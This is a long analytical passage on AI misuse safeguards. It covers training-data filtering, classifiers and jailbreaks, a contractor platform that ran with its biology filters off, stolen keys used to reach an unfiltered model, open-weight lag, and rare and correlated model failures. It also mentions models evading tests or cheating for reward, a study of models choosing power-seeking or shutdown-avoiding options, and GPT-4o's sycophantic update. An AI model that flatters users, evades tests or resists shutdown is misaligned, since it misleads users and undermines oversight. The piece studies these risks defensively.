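Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed this idea further with Anthropic in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, gives a model separate compartments for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised programming. A developer can keep or delete each one, so a single training run produces sixteen possible versions (2⁴). A vetted laboratory could then use a version that includes virology while the public gets one without it.

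Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and that the resulting models were about as resistant to retraining. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any product and is not sure it ever will.

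Rathi and Radford's method and GRAM both seem to become more effective as models grow, but only relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. Misuse depends on this absolute ability, so filtered models could become more dangerous even as the filter improves by the researchers' measure.

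Filtering mistakes may also do more harm as training datasets grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and their training data grew. If dangerous documents that a filter misses work the same way, a larger dataset needs a more accurate filter to give the same protection.

### Why knowledge is hard to separate

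Medicine and biology are different subjects, so a filter can learn to tell them apart. But vaccine research and weapons research may differ only in purpose, because designing a vaccine and making a virus worse both require understanding how the virus infects people and how the immune system responds. Removing only documents about weapons leaves this knowledge in the model, while removing the underlying virology makes the model less useful to medicine. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The success with medicine is therefore limited evidence that developers can separate good uses from bad ones within a field.

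Users can also supply what the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 questions written from the summaries of biology papers, with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. An agent with a search tool could find such text itself. The researchers think the model adds little in such cases, because a person could run the same search. This is less convincing when the person would not understand the results without help. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

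A capable enough model might also reason its way to the missing facts, as the scientists who first discovered them did. The experiments on filtering and compartments barely test this, because most used models with fewer than seven billion parameters, which are far weaker at reasoning than today's leading systems. In an online discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues reply that removal would still help, since working from supplied text takes extra computing power and gives the developer a chance to notice. That is a good reason to keep removal as one safeguard among several, but it depends on the developer being able to monitor users.

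Filtering facts out of a model's training data does not remove its behavioural tendencies. Studies that filtered out abusive text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. This limits what filtering can do about misalignment. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers, and O'Brien has been studying how much discussion of AI safety and testing appears in common training data. A model trained without this material might be worse at evading tests, but it can still learn to cheat if cheating earns a high score in training.

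### Biology and computer security

Biology is probably the field best suited to removing dangerous knowledge, because much of that knowledge consists of specific facts in a limited number of documents, and most users would never miss them. But success with language models does not carry over to every kind of AI. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that filtering training data gave much weaker protection in Evo 2, a narrow model trained on DNA, although the model's potentially harmful abilities are still too modest and unreliable for easy misuse.

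In computer security, the useful skill and the dangerous one are largely the same. Programmers who repair flaws and attackers who exploit them both have to find them first, by reading code, following what a program does with its input and testing their guesses. A model that could do none of this would be bad at programming, which is one of the main uses of AI.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model is also less effective here, because much of the information is in the program being examined, which an agent has to read in order to repair it.

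GRAM's cybersecurity compartment does not solve this problem. Roland and colleagues found that a model without the compartment became worse at predicting text about cybersecurity, but they did not test whether it could still find flaws in unfamiliar software. A model might be bad at predicting the text of a security manual and still spot the mistake in a program. Developers who want to sell the programming ability without helping attackers therefore have to control who uses it and for what.

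## Restricting use, and models that anyone can copy

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can leave dangerous abilities in the model and decide who gets to use them. Anthropic does this with its most capable public model, which it sells as Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Any customer can use Fable, which has strict limits on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser limits, and organisations that do security work or biomedical research have to apply to use it.

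The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a test that helps to explain the limits. Sixteen specialists worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 13 said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days. The model's scientific judgement was much weaker than its speed, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

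### One model, two sets of safeguards

The oldest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains a model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines similar ones. Users can often bypass this with a trick called a jailbreak, such as rewording the request or making it part of a story.

Anthropic therefore adds classifiers that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A classifier learns from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a recent update in which staff rewrote the rules with advice from experts, made new training examples from them and retrained the classifier.

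When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.2, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A student who triggers the classifier by accident still gets help, while an attacker gets no more than an older model would give. The first version, Fable 5, worked as intended. Anthropic found that it scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers were not triggered, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they were.

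Anthropic by default keeps 30 days of Fable traffic so that its monitoring can look for patterns that reveal a dangerous project split into harmless-looking questions. A security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), compares this to the logs that any security team keeps. It also reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and caught several only by looking across many requests. Some customers have contracts under which Anthropic stores nothing. For them, it is developing monitoring that runs on data in their own systems.

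A developer that finds someone misusing its model can close their account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from scams to biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But a banned user can open another account under a false name, so how well bans work depends on how well the developer checks identities.

Those checks are weak for ordinary customers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out every user until 1 July. Organisations that apply for Mythos are easier to check because there are fewer of them and staff can take their time.

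Developers can also release a model in stages. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. These included companies that repair widely used software, which gave them some time to find flaws before attackers had the same help. A public model of the same class followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

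### What a miss costs

Every classifier misses some dangerous requests and blocks some harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 dangerous requests and a billion harmless ones in a year. A classifier that misses 1% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones would let 100 dangerous requests through and block a million harmless ones. About 99% of the requests it blocks would be harmless, so people reviewing them would spend most of their time on false alarms.

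The developer can make the classifier stricter, which reduces the misses but adds false alarms. The rates in the second column are invented for illustration:

| | First setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous requests missed | 1% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous requests answered, of 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmless requests blocked, of a billion | 1 million | 10 million |

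The stricter setting blocks nine million more harmless requests to stop 90 more dangerous ones, or 100,000 false alarms for each dangerous answer prevented. If each false alarm wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, preventing one dangerous answer costs $100,000.

That is too much to spend on preventing fraud. A convincing scam letter might cost its victims $5,000, and a bank can sometimes refund them. But it can be worth spending that much to prevent an answer that helps with a biological weapon, even if such answers very rarely lead to harm. If one in 100,000 led to a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the average loss per answer would be $1 million, ten times the cost of preventing it. Much of the loss would also be deaths, which can't be reversed.

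The table treats every request as independent, which is too optimistic. An attacker can try again after a refusal, and 100 independent attempts against a 1% miss rate have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A wording that works once will probably work again for anyone who learns it.

### Where to draw the line

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August cut the number of requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, so Fable was not yet usable for professional drug development.

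Like data filtering, restricting use is difficult because the same science can serve treatments and weapons. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Limits on use work better here than removing knowledge, because a company can give a vetted laboratory fuller access without training a new model.

It is harder to decide which uses to block in computer security. The June shutdown followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more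 than 99% of the time, and accepted more false alarms in routine programming as a result.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, objected that nobody can separate attack from defence this finely, so either the classifiers let similar requests through or Fable loses much of its ability to write code. Anthropic's answer is to block a margin of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones, so that a small bypass reaches only the margin. This works for distinctive tasks such as linking several exploits into one attack, but much less well for finding a single flaw, which programmers need to do every day.

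Anthropic concedes that full resistance to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". It worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. Finding narrower jailbreaks has since become much faster. In October Anthropic compared an automated attacker with people who had competed for rewards to break its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks or months.

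This helps a developer find weaknesses before attackers do, but attackers can automate their attempts too. As long as the weights stay private, attackers have to make every attempt through an account that the developer can monitor and close.

### An eleven-month gap and a pause

Some requests need no jailbreak because no classifier checks them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

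The cause was a software setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off the blocking. It also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer saw a warning. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and people whose job was to attack the model had produced all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did no great harm, though it relies on Sonnet 5 not having missed conversations that mattered.

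Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were too short to matter, because building a weapon takes help over weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less sure, because an attacker might be stuck on a single problem that one conversation could solve.

The discovery matters mainly because it suggests there may be other gaps. Anthropic wrote its first Risk Report, in February, to assess its safeguards as well as its models, but did not consider the contractor platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. It found another problem in April, when a few contractors used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without the biology classifiers.

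Gaps like these can outweigh improvements to the classifier. If 1% of dangerous requests arrive by a route that has no classifier, and the classifier misses 1% of the others, about 2% get through. Reducing the classifier's miss rate to 0.1% would only lower the total to about 1.1%.

On 30 November, three weeks after Fable 5.2 went on sale, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. The pause is separate from a delay in training the next model, which ABC News reported the same day in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

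Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced both steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that whether someone can use an AI to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. The pause fits that view, since a company that doubts its safeguards can withhold its next model as long as it controls every copy.

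### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these safeguards are lost once a developer publishes a model's weights, and the developer can't recall the copies to restore them. The classifiers, account records and identity checks are on the developer's computers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the model. Refusal training comes with the weights, but whoever downloads them can remove it with further training. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, though O'Brien and colleagues found limits to that too.

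Open-weight models have advantages. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and independent researchers can examine how it works. Users also cannot lose access overnight because of a government order or a company's decision, as Fable's customers did in June.

How much danger this adds depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. He used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, so these figures describe general ability. In October, the research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), which covers only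 cybersecurity.

If both estimates are right, open models are catching up more slowly in hacking than in general, which is mildly reassuring. But with a lag of six to seven months, anyone in mid-October could download roughly the hacking ability that closed models had in March or April.

The practical gap for an attacker may be smaller than either figure. Fable, the public version of the best closed model, routes many security questions to Opus 4.8, which was already in use in June. An open model that matched Opus 4.8 would be as useful as Fable for those questions, without classifiers, records or a provider who could close the attacker's account.

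The lag also depends on how well closed developers protect their work. A rival can collect thousands of a model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. To make this harder, Anthropic shows users only summaries of much of the model's reasoning. In its tests, models trained on the summarised text gained clearly less in programming and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust".

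Anyone who stole the weights would eliminate the lag. Anthropic designed its security plan to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies, and explicitly excluded the most sophisticated state attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the temptation to steal the weights grows as the company closes easier ways to access the model.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in cyberattacks with AI agents from September, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. Resold access works when identity checks and account monitoring fail, so keeping a model's weights private is not enough to keep attackers out.

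Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. Many of the October breaches probably involved AI, but the figures do not show how many would have happened without it, and one flaw in a popular product can produce many reports. On 5 December, Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that campaigns using AI had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

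The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of known attacks, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This suggests that defenders mostly know what to do but have not done it. The finding is weaker evidence about future attacks, because the open models used in these attacks trail the best closed models by half a year.

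### Defences outside the model

If open models stay a few months behind closed ones, restrictions on closed models can only delay attackers from getting the same abilities. Safety then has to come from defences in the rest of society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model can't determine whether the email is for marketing or for a scam. An email provider has more evidence, because it can see who is sending the message and to how many people.

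Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and they want governments to use that time to reform institutions.

Defenders can use that time to repair software. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. But a repair protects a system only after someone installs it. Suppose that each month half of the systems still at risk receive a given repair. After three months, 12.5% of the systems remain open to attack, and after six months 1.6% do. An extra three months would therefore cut the number of vulnerable systems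 to an eighth.

Real repairs go less smoothly. Phones often update overnight, but a hospital scanner or a factory controller may run the same software for ten years. Once a repair is released, attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. A longer lag may make little difference for the systems that are slowest to update, and their owners would do better to disconnect them from the internet.

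If organisations change as slowly as expected, resilience will also be harder to achieve. A water company that takes years to adopt AI will probably take years to adopt better defences, while a small gang can switch to a new model in an afternoon. Slow adoption limits the harm AI does through companies and governments, but it doesn't hold back people who work outside them.

For biological attacks, a better place to intervene is the supply of physical materials, which an attacker usually needs. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare orders with the genes of known dangerous organisms and withhold any that match. This screening protects people even if the customer used a model with no safeguards.

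AI can weaken this check by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its gene no longer resembles the original. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) showed in computer tests that such redesigns could evade the screening software. They then worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the improved software caught about 97% of the redesigns most likely to function. An attacker may need only one of the remaining 3%, or one supplier that doesn't screen orders, and not every country requires screening.

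### Attacks with no affordable defence

The case for resilience assumes that a defence exists and that society can afford it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, just as developers can't recall a model's weights once they have published them.

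Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but among billions a few would, and no city could protect itself. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce something like this, and that it would very probably devastate civilisation unless governments became far better at preventing crimes and at acting together. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

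The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 do not look like a black ball, since ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of them. Software makers can also repair their products and send the repair to millions of machines within hours. Human bodies can't be repaired this way, and a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

In Anthropic's estimates, the risk from new kinds of biological weapon depends heavily on how many groups are able to develop one. According to Mowshowitz, the company gives each capable group a 1% to 10% chance of trying, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, it puts the chance that someone uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.2% for each group. Anthropic's upper estimate for the total risk is 2% per decade, which corresponds to about ten such groups.

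If AI gave a thousand groups the same chances, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 86% per decade (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). The number of groups is invented, and most small groups would still lack laboratories and practical skill. Anthropic's figures are uncertain too, and Mowshowitz thinks several are too low. But the calculation shows how a tolerable danger becomes intolerable when the ability to create it spreads from a few governments to many people, even if each of them remains very unlikely to succeed.

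Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and faster vaccine production would all help defend against a pandemic, whether natural or not. Anthropic estimates that even a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which would justify a great deal of spending on prevention. Because these defences exist, the biological threat may be less hopeless than Bostrom's homemade bomb. But they take years to build, so a government that starts only after the first attack will have them too late.

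Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone as a response to a true black ball, and acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse such surveillance. A rule that keeps the weights of the most dangerous models private would be much less intrusive, but it would have to bind every developer able to train such a model, in China as well as the United States. If Raschka's three-month lag holds, a model that anyone can download will match Fable 5.2's general ability by about February 2027.

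## Small failure rates across very many copies

An attack can be probable even if each of a thousand potential attackers is unlikely to carry one out, and the same arithmetic applies to accidents. A model that almost never does anything dangerous will still do so regularly if people use it often enough. Developers test a model on thousands or perhaps millions of cases, but customers then use it billions of times, so tests can easily miss behaviour that occurs every day after release.

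### From one use to billions

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and that the uses are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p. All of N uses go well with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The expected number of failures is simply N × p. While that number is far below one, it nearly equals the chance of a failure. Beyond that, the chance levels off near 100% but the number of failures keeps growing. For a model that fails once in a million uses:

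| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The row for three million uses also applies to testing. If the true failure rate were one in a million, three million tests would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

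Suppose each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had ten sessions a week (an invented figure), for a total of 12 billion sessions. If OpenAI tested a new model in a million sessions and found no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 36,000 failures a week. The true number might be zero, but the test could not show that. To lower that limit to one failure a week, OpenAI would need 36 billion test sessions without a failure, equal to three weeks of all ChatGPT traffic.

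### Why most failures stay small

Few failures grow into catastrophes. If q is the chance that a given failure does, the expected number of catastrophes is N × p × q. At 36,000 failures a week, or about 1.9 million a year, the expected rate is one catastrophe roughly every 530 years if q is one in a billion, and one about every five years if q is one in ten million.

Several things usually have to go wrong before a failure does great harm. A dangerous answer does harm only if the person who reads it wants to use it and has the skill and materials. An agent that deletes the wrong database usually damages one company, which may have a backup. Someone often notices and switches the agent off. If four such barriers worked independently and each stopped 99% of failures, one failure in 100 million would get past all four.

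Nobody has measured q for catastrophes, so any estimate depends on reasoning about the barriers. The value of q also changes as deployers give agents more access. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe because agents are gaining abilities faster than they are becoming reliable. In 2022 a typical bad case was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

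### Forecasting what a test is too small to show

The rule of three uses only the fact that a test produced no failure. A tester can learn more by measuring how close each test came to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a measure called elicitation probability. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question might get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. That question has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and a tester who asks it once will almost certainly miss the danger.

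Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include questions with even higher ones. Jones and colleagues predict how high these probabilities will get using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

The method first measures the elicitation probability of each question in a small test. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. For many distributions, theory predicts that these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the worst question's score in a much larger set.

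In terms of probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides the logarithm of the worst question's probability by a constant. In this invented example the constant is two, so the exponent goes from −8 to −4, −2 and −1:

| Questions asked | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
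| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would probably see nothing wrong. But among 100,000 questions, there would be one question that gets a dangerous answer one time in ten.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000, then compared the forecast with the actual worst case. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a very wide margin.

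For safety, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, while a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. The method also worked fairly well on behaviour that no user had asked for. A model was given 100,000 different descriptions of its job and answered multiple-choice questions in which one option let it gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest chance of choosing that option were off by five percentage points on average. The questions were artificial, though, and a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

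The method improves on counting failures, but it has been tried only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and going from a million test sessions to 12 billion is a factor of 12,000. It also assumes that the test questions resemble those users will ask, whereas attackers change their approach when one fails. Finally, the tester has to specify the dangerous behaviour beforehand to measure how close the model came to it.

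### Usual and dependable performance

A high average score can also hide failures on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times. The paper then calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

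The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all sixteen tries right only 85.8% of the time. Differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all sixteen had to be right.

If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking again can correct an intermittent error, but it doesn't help when every copy of the model miscounts the same picture.

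Checking a similar question does not help much either. When one of the twelve best models made errors within a family of four versions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried one of those three would have found no problem.

These results probably overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. Misread images also caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen than for one that works with text. But the same errors recur on every try, so the independence assumed so far is unrealistic.

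### When failures share a cause

If a million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day, one fails per day on average. If each failure has its own cause, there are at most two failures on most days, and the owners can deal with them as they come. If all failures have the same cause, almost every day passes without any, but on a rare day every agent fails at once.

| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
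|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Ten or more failures on the same day | Once in about 25,000 years | Once in about 2,700 years |
| All million on the same day | Never, in practice | Once in about 2,700 years |

Failures that happen all at once can do far more harm than failures spread out over time, even if the average rate is the same. A bank can correct one wrong payment a day almost indefinitely, but a million wrong payments in a day could leave it unable to work out who owns what. Any backup that runs on the same model would make the same mistake.

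Engineers who design nuclear plants and other systems with backups often describe this with the beta-factor model, a simple common-cause model. It divides each component's chance of failure, p, into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from causes that hit all the components together, and the rest comes from causes that hit one at a time. For two pumps, the chance that both fail is:

> βp + ((1 − β)p)²

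Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each fails one time in 1,000 when the plant needs it. With no shared causes, both fail one time in a million. If only 10% of failures have a shared cause, such as dirty fuel, both fail about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A third pump would barely improve on that, because dirty fuel would stop it too.

For AI agents, the figure of one failure in 2,700 years assumes that the shared cause is as rare as a single agent's failure, but it may be much more common. Suppose the developer updates the model every month, and one update in 1,000 has a serious flaw that the tests miss and that makes every agent fail once. All the agents would then fail together about once every 83 years. With ten such developers, this would happen to one of them about every eight years.

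The flawed updates would add an average of 33 failures a day to the one that happens anyway, so β would be about 97%. But someone counting failures would probably see only one a day for decades, and could easily conclude that β was zero.

Such a flaw could reach a large part of the economy because, according to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models. Insurers can cover a million separate small losses because the total hardly changes from year to year, but they could go bankrupt if all their customers claimed on the same day. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model. Stein notes that some regulators already monitor how much critical organisations depend on a few language models. Failures can also become linked after release if agents pick up bad behaviour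 from one another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A faulty update of this kind reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025. There were 500 million of them each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made GPT‑4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, but it also encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

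The update went through the usual tests before release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. More trial users would not have helped, because the company was measuring whether people liked the answers. The rule of three likewise applies only if the tester would recognise a failure.

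OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted five or six days.

OpenAI could recover quickly because it controlled every copy of the model, which would not be true of an open-weight model. The speed would have helped less if the harm had been irreversible. An agent that moves money or controls equipment could do a lot of damage in the five days it took to withdraw the flattering model.

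### Whether different models fail differently

A business could protect itself by using models from several companies. This should work well against faulty updates, because two companies are unlikely to release the same flaw in the same week. It works less well against mistakes that many models share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company were especially likely to share errors, but the more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is discouraging because customers want the most accurate models.

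Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so the 60% does not show how often models fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

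Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes. With k models and an average correlation of r between their errors, the number is:

> k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Some of the shared errors may come from the test itself, because Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and those people disagreed on many of the items.

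Voting did even worse on questions with more definite answers. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The newest models also fail some of the same questions. In one family of spatial puzzles from *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, though they rarely missed the other three versions.

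Shared errors are a particular problem when one AI checks another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If the models do so with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance is:

> p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and its checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%, so about five times as many errors get past the check.

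Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on fixed sets of true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. A business choosing a checker should probably care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

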